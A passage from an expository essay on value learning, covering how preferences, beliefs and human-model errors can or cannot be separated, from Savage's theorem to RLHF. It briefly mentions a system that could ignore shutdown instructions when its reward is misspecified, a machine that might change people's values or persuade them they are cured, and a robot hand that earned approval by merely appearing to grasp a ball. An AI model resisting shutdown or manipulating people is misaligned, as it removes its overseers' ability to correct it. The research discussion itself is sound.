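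Leonard Savage proved a theorem in 1954 that seems to show behaviour can separate what people want from what they believe. Anyone whose preferences obey his axioms acts as if they had one set of probabilities and one utility function, whose units and zero point are arbitrary. This uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if it is sunny and one that pays £10 if it rains. If £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, she must think sun and rain equally likely. But if £10 is worth three times as much to her when it is sunny, she must think the chance of sun is 25%.

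The axioms rule out some changes of taste, such as preferring tea to coffee in the sun and coffee to tea in the rain. But they can't rule out the explanation that she expects rain, because it describes exactly the same preferences as the other explanation.

The theorem also requires more data than anyone could collect. The alignment researcher Abram Demski points out in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) that the theorem requires a person's preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, and that many of these assignments make no sense. In the packing example, one of them would give the woman sunburn if it rained all weekend.

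### Which outcomes keep their value?

In 1987 Herman Rubin looked for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour, starting from axioms that were as weak as possible, but the axioms led back to Bayesian behaviour. They gave only a combined weight for each state and outcome, with no way to divide it into a prior and a utility. This is why Rubin said that only the product of prior and utility matters for decisions.

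Designers could try to separate beliefs from values by finding something that is worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, show that the resulting probabilities depend on what the designers pick. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader at both rates, the trader thinks the rates are equally likely. But the trader is then also indifferent between winning 100 yen at the lower rate and 200 yen at the higher one. If yen are instead worth the same at both rates, and 200 yen are worth twice as much as 100, the trader thinks the lower rate is twice as likely as the higher one. Each assumption gives a unique probability for the lower rate, 1/2 under the first and 2/3 under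 the second.

Schervish and colleagues also prove that we can find a unique utility function without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state. Their method uses hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment, such as drawing a ball from an urn, decides both the prize and the state. We could ask the woman whether she would rather have rain with boots for certain, or a 20% chance of sun with sandals and an 80% chance of sun with boots. Suppose sun with boots is worth 0 to her. If sun with sandals is worth 10 and rain with boots is worth 2, both options are worth 2 and she is indifferent. If they are worth 20 and 1.33, the gamble is worth 4 and she prefers it.

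This separates the two explanations because the question supplies the probabilities, so her own beliefs about the weather no longer matter. But nobody can offer her a choice of weather, so the machine has to rely on what she says she would choose. The method therefore depends on her honesty and her ability to imagine the choice.

Real choices can also help separate what people want from what they believe, when people can affect which state occurs. Someone who pays to make a house fire less likely reveals something about how bad a fire would be for them, although we still need to know how much they think the payment reduces the risk.

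Another approach is to accept that several sets of probabilities fit the same preferences and choose one by convention. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives axioms for people whose utilities depend on events, finds that the probabilities are not unique, and offers economic reasons for selecting one set. The selected probabilities may be useful in economics, but they needn't be what the person believes. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that theories which imply the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent. If so, there can be a fact about whether the woman expects rain even though her preferences don't reveal it.

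### The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

Savage's theory keeps states and outcomes separate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without this division. In it, every proposition has both a probability and a desirability, which is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far preferences between propositions determine these numbers. More than one set of probabilities usually fits the same preferences.

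For example, the table describes two patients waiting for a test result.

| Result | Probability for a neutral patient | Desirability for a neutral patient | Probability for an optimistic but fearful patient | Desirability for an optimistic but fearful patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| No change | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Relapse | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The optimistic patient thinks a relapse is half as likely as the neutral patient does, but dreads it twice as much. Both rank every piece of news in the same order. Learning that the result is not a relapse is worth 0.5 to the neutral patient and 0.4 to the optimistic one, so both rank it between "recovery" and "no change". Learning that it is not a recovery is worth −0.5 and −0.67 respectively, so both rank it between "no change" and "relapse".

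When the average desirability of all the possibilities is 0, as it is here, we can get from one patient to the other with:

new probability = old probability × (1 + c × old desirability)

new desirability = old desirability / (1 + c × old desirability)

The table uses c = 0.5, but any other c that keeps all the probabilities positive would also preserve the ranking. The probabilities are unique if there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for the patient.

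Demski has used this result to argue against a sharp distinction between values and beliefs. Many value-learning proposals would divide a person into a utility function, a set of beliefs and a model of their irrationality, then combine the utility function with better beliefs. Suppose an operation leads to recovery 70% of the time and relapse 30% of the time, and nothing will change without it. A machine using these correct probabilities would calculate that the operation is worth 0.4 with the neutral patient's desirabilities and −0.13 with the fearful patient's, so it should recommend the operation only in the first case.

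This is a strong objection to separating what people want from what they believe using their preferences alone. The objection is weaker if the machine can also ask the patient how likely a relapse seems, although it then needs a reason to trust the answer.

### When beliefs or rewards are known

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers try to separate what people want from what they believe when people make a series of choices. These choices depend on the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. We can infer from behaviour only how much better one action seems to the person than another in each state, and this difference combines the immediate reward with the expected consequences. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with 10 states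 and 3 actions has 321 unknown numbers, while a complete record of the person's behaviour supplies 20.

Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about some of the unknowns, and in sport they can sometimes treat the reward as known. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances. The assumption about the reward is reasonable, though a player might sometimes want to save energy or hide a tactic for later.

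Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a more general theorem of this kind, proved by Richens and Everitt. If we know an agent's utility function, and the agent chooses well under many changes to its environment, we can work out its causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose an agent wants only to cure patients and knows that one drug cures 60% of them. A second drug works only on patients with a certain gene. If the agent switches to the second drug once 75% of patients have the gene, it must believe that the drug cures 80% of those who have it, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

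The inference depends on knowing the utility function. If the agent also subtracted 0.1 from the second drug's utility for its side effects, the same switch would mean it believed the drug cured 93% of patients with the gene. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both a goal and a world model from behaviour alone, even in principle.

Value learning tries to infer people's rewards, so the designers need to know people's beliefs. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which researchers can then estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. A machine that made it would conclude that the man in the shop who mistook anchovies for tuna wanted anchovies.

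*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) also starts from known probabilities. One of its examples is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose she treats everyone whose risk is at least 20%. At that threshold, her two possible mistakes are equally bad in expectation, so she must consider missing a heart attack four times as bad as treating someone who isn't having one.

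A doctor's decisions reveal their priorities only when the diagnosis is uncertain. If every test were conclusive, any sensible doctor would treat all the patients with heart attacks and nobody else, whatever their priorities. Laidlaw and Russell prove that nobody can identify the trade-off from such clear decisions. When the decisions are uncertain, estimating the threshold twice as precisely takes about twice as many decisions, and fewer are needed if many patients have a risk near the threshold.

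But the estimate is wrong if the doctor's beliefs are wrong. If she thinks a patient at her treatment threshold has a 40% risk when the true risk is 20%, she considers a missed heart attack only 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell partly allow for this kind of error. They show that the learner can still find the trade-off if the doctor ignores some of the available information and the learner knows what she ignores. Under further conditions, the learner doesn't need to know what she ignores.

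Rawat and Rust also cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments can be enough to identify their rewards, up to a constant, if actions have different enough consequences in each. But this works only if we know what the person believes in each environment, and people who have just moved to a new one are especially likely to misjudge it.

Rawat and Rust discuss research showing that, despite this ambiguity, certain predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour. They also describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. It estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Travellers often know the roads they use, so assuming their beliefs are accurate is more reasonable than it would be for,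 say, patients choosing a treatment they have never had.

### What an evaluator thinks an AI did

People who train AI systems by judging their behaviour may be mistaken about what the systems did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did. If designers knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good.

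In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour and attaches a reward to each:

true score of a behaviour = sum over features of (actual strength × reward)

feedback on an observation = sum over features of (believed strength × reward)

The learner is given the feedback, the features, and how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. It has to infer the rewards and then the true scores.

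In one example, a child called Alice cares about four features of stories. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral, 1 to a non-linear story with a moral, and 0 to a scary story with a moral. A fourth story has three times as much non-linear storytelling as the second and twice as strong a moral, and she gives it 4. The only rewards that fit are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for morals. These four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any story built from these features.

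If we already knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike morals, we could leave out the scary story, because the prior would supply the missing information.

Feedback doesn't always determine the true scores, and Lang and Forré define exactly what remains unknown:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ V)

V is the set of rewards that the designers consider possible. The set ker(ℰ) contains every change to the rewards that would leave all the feedback the same, and Λ converts those changes into changes in the true scores. If the only resulting change is zero, the designers can work out the true scores exactly.

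Their example of a remaining ambiguity is an evaluator who scores computer code and doesn't notice a security vulnerability in one sample. If the evaluator doesn't believe any sample is vulnerable, the feedback contains no information about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours them fits just as well as one that penalises them. Adding a sample in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator is still wrong about the first sample.

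Suppose, for example, that valid code is worth 1 to the evaluator and a vulnerability is worth −10. The evaluator gives 1 to the valid sample with the unnoticed vulnerability and −9 to the valid sample with the noticed one. A learner that accounts for the missed vulnerability correctly infers −10. A learner that assumes the evaluator sees everything has two samples with the same features but different scores, and if it minimises squared error, it infers −5. Both learners have the same data and training objective, so the error comes only from the second learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs.

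Designers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that they can use a more flexible belief model if it meets two conditions. It must be able to represent every combination of true scores and feedback that the correct model can, and the feedback must leave no ambiguity under the flexible model. However, the flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

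They also point out that some belief models are useless. A model with a single feature called "goodness" would fit any feedback, but the designers would already need to know the person's values to specify how much goodness each behaviour contains. The method therefore depends on beliefs being easier to find out than values. That seems plausible for whether someone noticed a bug, but less so for whether they think a policy is fair.

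### How far behaviour narrows the possibilities

Behaviour can help predict what an agent would do in a new environment, even when it doesn't single out one set of beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much it reveals. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics would also apply to a person who met the same assumptions. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever its own model of the world predicts will bring the highest utility, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the original environment. It also assumes that the observer sees the decisions, the results and the utilities.

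In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to be healthy. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. A works for half of these patients and B for all of them, while each treatment works for a third of the rest. The AI then has to treat patients who all have good blood pressure because of another drug. Two causal models that fit everything the observer has seen give opposite predictions:

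| What the AI might believe | Patients healthy with A | Patients healthy with B | Treatment it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second possible model | 80% | 40% | A |

The difference arises because patients with naturally good blood pressure may differ from the others in unrecorded ways, and the models make different predictions about how the others would respond once the drug improved their blood pressure.

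Bellot and colleagues prove exact limits on such disagreements. Before seeing any behaviour, an observer knows only that B's advantage over A, in the AI's opinion, is between −1 and 1. The observations narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the AI could still prefer either treatment. In other cases the range excludes zero, and the observer can be sure that the agent will avoid one option. The range is more likely to exclude zero if the new conditions were already common in the original environment. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't infer anything from its past behaviour about which option it will prefer.

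These results assume that the observer knows the utilities. When the AI's idea of health differs from the one the observer measures, the range for B's advantage widens again. If the AI's idea agrees with the observer's at least 90% of the time when the observer considers a patient healthy, the advantage is between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how the two ideas are related, the advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

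Value learning resembles this last case, because the machine has to infer the utility. A range could still be enough for a cautious machine, which may only need to establish that the person would not want a particular action. But the machine would need an assumption connecting what it can measure to what the person cares about, and it can't get that from behaviour.

Bellot and colleagues also show that we can infer very little about some moral beliefs from behaviour. Suppose a decision is unfair if the person affected would have done better or worse had they belonged to another group. Whatever an agent does, it could believe that group membership makes no difference, so nobody can prove from its behaviour that it meant to be unfair.

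### Values about things people cannot see

In these examples, the person and the machine at least share concepts, such as sun and rain or health and illness. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that they may not. Some things people value, such as other people's happiness, are latent variables, meaning parts of their model of the world that they infer instead of observing directly. People also want these things to be real, and not merely to believe that they are.

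Wentworth imagines a machine that learns by showing someone pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. In some worlds a genocide is taking place but doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks these worlds as highly as peaceful ones. In a few others the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The machine may infer that people want genocides kept out of the news.

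Even if a person is perfectly rational, we can't infer from their choices how much they value things those choices don't affect. If we added 5 to the utility of everything that could happen on a sunny day, the woman would pack the same shoes, so her packing can't show whether she is glad when the sun shines. Wentworth gives the example of the happiness of people we will never meet. We may care about it a great deal, but if we can't influence it, our behaviour provides no evidence that we do.

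Some of the things people value may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in a machine's accurate model of the world corresponds to what the person wants. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma, because the machine may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but the person's utility function may not be defined in the machine's own model. The machine needs to find out which things in the world, if any, the person's concepts refer to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

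A reviewer of Wentworth's post replies that people learn, so we should treat their world model as a prior instead of a fixed theory. In this proposal, a person has a basic set of concepts and considers many detailed hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis comes with a map from its states back to the basic concepts, and the person's utility function scores the result. The utility function then applies to all the hypotheses, including ones the person hasn't thought of. This works if the basic concepts fit the real world at all, which is doubtful for a concept like ghosts.

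The reviewer also thinks that the machine should adopt the person's prior as well as their utility function, so that using the machine is rational by the person's own standards. The machine could still do better than the person because it would have other sources of information and more computing power.

Demski separates several problems that people tend to discuss together under Wentworth's name for them:

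- People can't evaluate complicated options well, so a machine shouldn't simply aim for whatever they rate highly.
- Designers can't write out human values in full, and need a short specification that leads the machine to learn them.
- Behaviour fits many combinations of values, beliefs and irrationality.
- The machine may not use the concepts in which people express their values.
- A machine that is uncertain about people's values may try to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

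Demski thinks Wentworth is mainly concerned with the mismatch between people's concepts and a machine's, and uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could understand only the simple picture, while a machine's model included all the links but had no separate variable for depression. The machine should be better at helping, but its model would lack the thing people want to get rid of. It shouldn't try to convince people that they are cured, and it would do a poor job if it used their simpler model.

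Wentworth suggests translating between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that people should judge the machine's model by whether they believe it tracks what they care about. For example, we can trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is over our own, even if we don't understand the psychiatrist's theory. Judging the model this way doesn't require the machine and the person to share concepts, but it relies on people's beliefs about who is trustworthy, which may be wrong. More broadly, Demski proposes that machines should learn people's standards for good reasoning as well as their values.

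Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disagrees with how the problem is set up, saying in comments on Demski's post that people don't have utility functions. Turner sees human values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each of which makes certain thoughts and actions more or less likely. If someone discovers that ghosts don't exist, the few shards that depended on ghosts stop mattering, while the rest still lead the person to protect their family. Turner also denies that anyone could have a shard that values avoiding ice cream but makes them buy it. In Turner's view, an influence that makes people buy ice cream is a shard for ice cream, so goals and rationality are not entirely separate in people.

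This is a reasonable answer to the ghost example, and a reason to give little weight to the reversed planner–reward pairs that behaviour alone can't exclude. Demski replies that the problem doesn't depend on utility functions, and suggests working with people's expected values without assuming a utility function behind them. They also agree that their dispute was partly about words, because what Turner calls the inductive biases of human learning is close to what Demski calls a prior.

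But Turner's view doesn't make it easier to correct people's beliefs while keeping their values. The woman might pack sandals out of a habit she formed on sunny holidays. The habit combines what she likes with what she expects, and it doesn't determine which shoes she would want if she knew it would rain.

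## Can one part be checked while the others are uncertain?

Designers will never have a complete account of what people believe or what mistakes they make. So they need to know whether they can test one assumption before settling the others, and how much harm one wrong assumption would do. Statisticians face the same questions when they choose a prior.

### Judging a prior by its predictions

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue that we can rarely choose a prior without thinking about the likelihood, even though in principle the prior contains only what we knew before collecting any data. Their main example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more girls than the others, with a standard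 error of 3.3. If we start with a flat prior, which treats every difference as equally likely, the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%.

The flat prior treats an 8-point difference as no less likely than a tiny one, although known differences between groups of parents are about half a point or less. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.007. The flat prior would still work well in a study of the same size used to look for real differences of 5 points or more.

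A value learner can have the same problem. Suppose a designer who knows nothing about someone's taste in drinks makes every utility gap between −100 and 100 equally likely. If β is 1, anyone with a gap of more than 4.6 in either direction chooses their preferred drink more than 99% of the time, and about 95% of the prior lies in that range. The prior therefore implies a 97% probability that the person will choose the same drink ten times out of ten. If β is 0.01, that probability is only 1%. We can't say whether the prior is reasonable without knowing β.

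This calculation is a simple prior predictive check, in which an analyst draws values from the prior, uses the likelihood to simulate data from them, and checks whether the data look plausible. The designers of a value learner would draw reward functions from the prior, use the human model to simulate people who have them, and check whether the simulated people behave like real ones. This is easier than judging the prior directly, because most people know that people sometimes vary their drinks, but few have an opinion about whether a utility gap of 30 is large.

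The check tests the prior and the human model together, so a pass doesn't show that either is right. For example, with a prior symmetric around zero, β = 1 and β = −1 give the same predictions.

More data won't always make the prior irrelevant either. Gelman and colleagues discuss models in which the data determine only a combination of two quantities, so the prior on one affects the estimate of the other however large the sample. In the tea example, the prior on β would still affect the estimated gap after a million cups.

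### Including the situation

*The experiment is just as important as the likelihood* (Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman, 2019) tries a prior predictive check on a model of human choices in an experiment where people pump up a simulated balloon. Each pump earns more money, but they lose it all if the balloon bursts. The model estimates how much risk a person takes when sober, tipsy and drunk.

The simulated people pumped the balloon as many as 200 times, while the real participant never went beyond 10. The prior seemed absurd, but narrowing it hardly changed the conclusions about drinking, according to *Against Arianism 3* (2019), a blog post about the study. This made the researchers look again, and they found that they had left out the possibility of the balloon bursting. If it has a 10% chance of bursting at each pump, the probability of reaching 200 pumps is less than one in a billion. Once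 they included bursting, the predictions became reasonable.

The original model omitted bursts because their probability was known and didn't depend on the person's attitude to risk. Omitting them didn't affect the posterior, but it had a large effect on the predictions. A check on a value learner would likewise have to simulate people's situation, including what they could do and what could interrupt them, even where the inference doesn't need this.

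A commenter on the post objects that choosing a prior to suit the experiment may not be Bayesian, since a prior should express what someone believes. Another commenter replies that people often know more about what data to expect than about abstract quantities, so their predictions are a good way to find out what they believe. The reply seems right for utilities, since nobody observes them.

### How wrong can the human model be?

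*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) covers which errors in the human model are harmless if everything else is right. Skalse and Abate assume a finite number of states and actions and unlimited data. The machine uses a wrong human model to find a reward function that explains the person's behaviour exactly. The error is harmless if this reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order.

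| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose perfectly | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

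Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water. They choose tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%. They choose water more often than coffee because it is nearest. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that tea is best, but it ranks water above coffee. It will serve the right drink while tea is available, but if the tea runs out, it will serve water instead of coffee.

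The result about β is compatible with the earlier finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful. With unlimited data, a wrong positive β only scales the inferred rewards up or down, which leaves their order unchanged. The error still matters if the machine has to compare those rewards with something else, such as the extra cost of tea.

### Small errors about time and chance

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount (how much the person values later rewards) or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that an almost correct discount would still give an almost correct reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, 1 means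 that they rank them in opposite ways, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. No error in the discount is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in an environment where actions make no difference.

The proof uses potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another. Suppose someone can go straight home or stop at a café on the way, and both steps of the detour are worth 0 to them. A machine that assumes a discount of 0.90 could equally well infer that the first step is worth 900 and the second −1,000, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 is also 0. But if the person's discount is really 0.91, the detour would be worth 900 − 0.91 × 1,000, or −10, under these inferred rewards, instead of 0. If the error in the discount were only 0.001, rewards ten times as large would have the same effect.

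Errors about probabilities work in a similar way. Suppose the machine estimates that a bus has a 50% chance of being on time, when the true figure is 51%. If the reward is 1,000 for arriving on time and −1,000 for arriving late, the machine calculates an average reward of 0, but the true average is 20.

This is a serious problem because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of people's discount rates vary considerably. But the guarantee covers every possible reward function, including strange ones in which huge rewards almost cancel out. If the designers knew that every step was worth between −10 and 10, a discount error of 0.01 could change the value of the detour by at most 0.2. The damage from an error in the human model therefore depends on the prior, which is a good reason to analyse the two together. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in this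 way, but warn that the true one must remain among them. If it doesn't, more data can't restore it, and the system may ignore instructions to shut down, as Carey's wrongly programmed robot did.

They also prove that slightly wrong choice frequencies can lead to the opposite reward function. For example, someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to someone who picks it 49.9% of the time. This is less serious than it sounds because their measure of the distance between reward functions ignores the size of the rewards. Reversing a very weak preference therefore counts as the largest possible error, even though it would leave the person barely worse off.

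### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove a pessimistic theorem for cases where people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any data and any assumed human model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose rewards the machine infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

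Such a person would be very odd. Hong and colleagues construct them by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. It is as if a driver were unusually likely to turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees, but not by 12.2 or 12.4. They therefore look for conditions that rule this out, and prove that:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence of the real person from the human model

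The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, in the situations the person meets. The number c must be positive, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for an action must never make that action less attractive. Hong and colleagues give the example that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. They also describe a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

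The size of c matters too. Suppose the true gap between tea and coffee is 1, and the person picks tea 80% of the time because their β is 1.39. With β = 1, a gap of 1 would lead them to pick tea only 73% of the time, so a machine that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1.39, a squared error of 0.15. If the prior rules out gaps larger than 2, the theorem limits the squared error to 0.24. If the prior allows gaps as large as 5, the limit is about 14, which is too loose to be useful. People with a gap that large almost never choose the worse drink, so their choices reveal little about its size. The prior therefore again determines how much an error in the human model could matter.

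Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real human demonstrations in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites similar experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong human models could cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

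The theorem covers people who are short-sighted or wrong about how the world works, although Skalse and Abate found no guarantee for such errors. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which rules out the alternative explanation of the café trip, with its rewards of 900 and −1,000. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a machine that chooses among a few well-understood reward functions than to a large neural network that could represent almost any reward.

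Hong and colleagues point out that some new environments would greatly magnify even a small error in the reward, so their theorem bounds that error but not the harm from acting on the reward.

### Options the person never considered

A machine can also be wrong about what someone could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

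Using the framework of reward-rational choice, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes to a robot across four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. The robot's uniform prior included the true reward function. Its model of the person used either the set of routes the person had considered or a different set. For each type of error in the assumed set, the researchers tested six random pairs of true and assumed sets on each grid.

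The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good route, but the average loss varied widely. The robot tended to become overconfident if it assumed too few options and underconfident if it assumed too many. The worst errors occurred when the robot's assumed options and the person's actual options each included routes that the other lacked, and the best route was only among the robot's. The loss could then be ten times the largest loss for otherwise similar errors.

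In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because people take "goal" to mean the end of the route. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person hadn't thought of that route, so they demonstrated a long one through lava, and the robot learned a badly wrong reward function.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors do no harm on average. The result holds only if the person would make the same choice from either set and each error is exactly as likely as its reverse. For example, the robot must be as likely to leave out an option the person considered as to add one they didn't. The theorem offers little reassurance, because real designers probably don't make such balanced mistakes.

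A robot can easily detect one kind of error without knowing what the person wants. If the person chooses something the robot thought was impossible, the robot's set of possible choices must be too small. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. This check can't detect a set that is too large, because everything the person chooses will already be in it.

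Collecting more data can make this second kind of error worse. Suppose the shopper would prefer the plain packet by 1 unit of utility, but never notices it and so always buys the flashy one. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that the shopper prefers the plain packet by 1 or the flashy one by 1, and assumes β = 1. Each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the flashy packet by 2.7. If the robot starts with even odds, it is 73% sure of the wrong answer after one purchase and 99.3% sure after five. Even if it starts 99% sure of the right answer, the odds are 222 to 1 in favour of the wrong one after ten purchases.

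The robot could notice that something is wrong, because someone who preferred the flashy packet by only 1 would still buy the plain one 27% of the time. The probability of ten flashy purchases in a row is about 4%, and of twenty about 0.2%. But if the robot's prior also allows very large gaps, it can explain the purchases perfectly by concluding that the shopper strongly prefers flashy packaging, so the more flexible prior improves the fit while hiding the error in the human model.

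### People who disagree for unrecorded reasons

Many value learners combine choices from different people as if they all came from one person. Suppose an office machine can serve only one drink. Of 100 colleagues, 55 prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, while 45 prefer coffee to water and water to tea. The machine asks them to compare every pair of drinks equally often, but it doesn't record who answers. It then fits one utility to each drink using the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

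| Drink | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted utility, with water set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| Tea | 55% | 0.99 |
| Water | 22.5% | 0 |

The training objective leads the machine to serve coffee, although a majority prefers tea to either alternative. At the best fit, each drink's predicted share of wins must equal its observed share, so drinks with more wins receive higher utilities. Ranking options by their average share of wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Nobody in the office chose this rule, and the designer may not know that the machine uses it.

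Coffee may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Oddly, though, adding water, which everyone likes less than coffee, changes the winner under this rule from tea to coffee. Without water, tea would win by 55 to 45. Comparing some pairs more often than others could also change the winner, so choices about data collection can affect whose preferences count.

Checking the predictions would reveal the problem here. The fitted utilities imply that tea beats coffee 37% of the time, while the observed figure is 55%. If the machine had compared only tea and coffee, however, it would have fitted the data perfectly. A single person who slightly prefers tea and sometimes chooses by mistake would produce the same figures as an office whose members disagree. Recording who made each choice would separate these explanations, but even with a better human model, someone would still have to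 make a value judgement about how to weigh the two groups.

### Testing the human model separately

Designers can test the human model on its own by using tasks with known rewards, and they may not need to know the whole reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a study by Milliken and Hollinger, who estimated how skilled drivers were by assuming only that the drivers didn't want to hit obstacles. The theorem by Hong and colleagues is another reason to run such tests, because under its conditions a better human model lowers the limit on the error in the learned reward.

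The result is difficult to apply to other settings. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that laboratory measures of traits such as impulsivity often correlate weakly with questionnaires and change from one session to the next. A β measured on easy choices in a laboratory may therefore be wrong for the same person choosing a medical treatment. The designers can test this too, but only with medical choices for which they already know what the person wants.

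## Is preference training of language models one joint inference?

Companies commonly train language models on people's judgements of the models' replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method combines evaluators' comparisons, an existing language model and a training objective. Some researchers interpret this combination as a single Bayesian update.

### From comparisons to a trained model

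Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe the usual three stages of preference training. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. This model then writes pairs of replies to prompts, evaluators pick the better reply in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts those choices. Finally, the engineers train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, now called the reference model.

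The reward model relies on a model of human choice called Bradley–Terry, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options with a rationality parameter of 1. The odds of preferring reply A to reply B are therefore exp(reward of A − reward of B).

The last stage maximises:

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this section, β is the weight on the penalty and not the rationality parameter.

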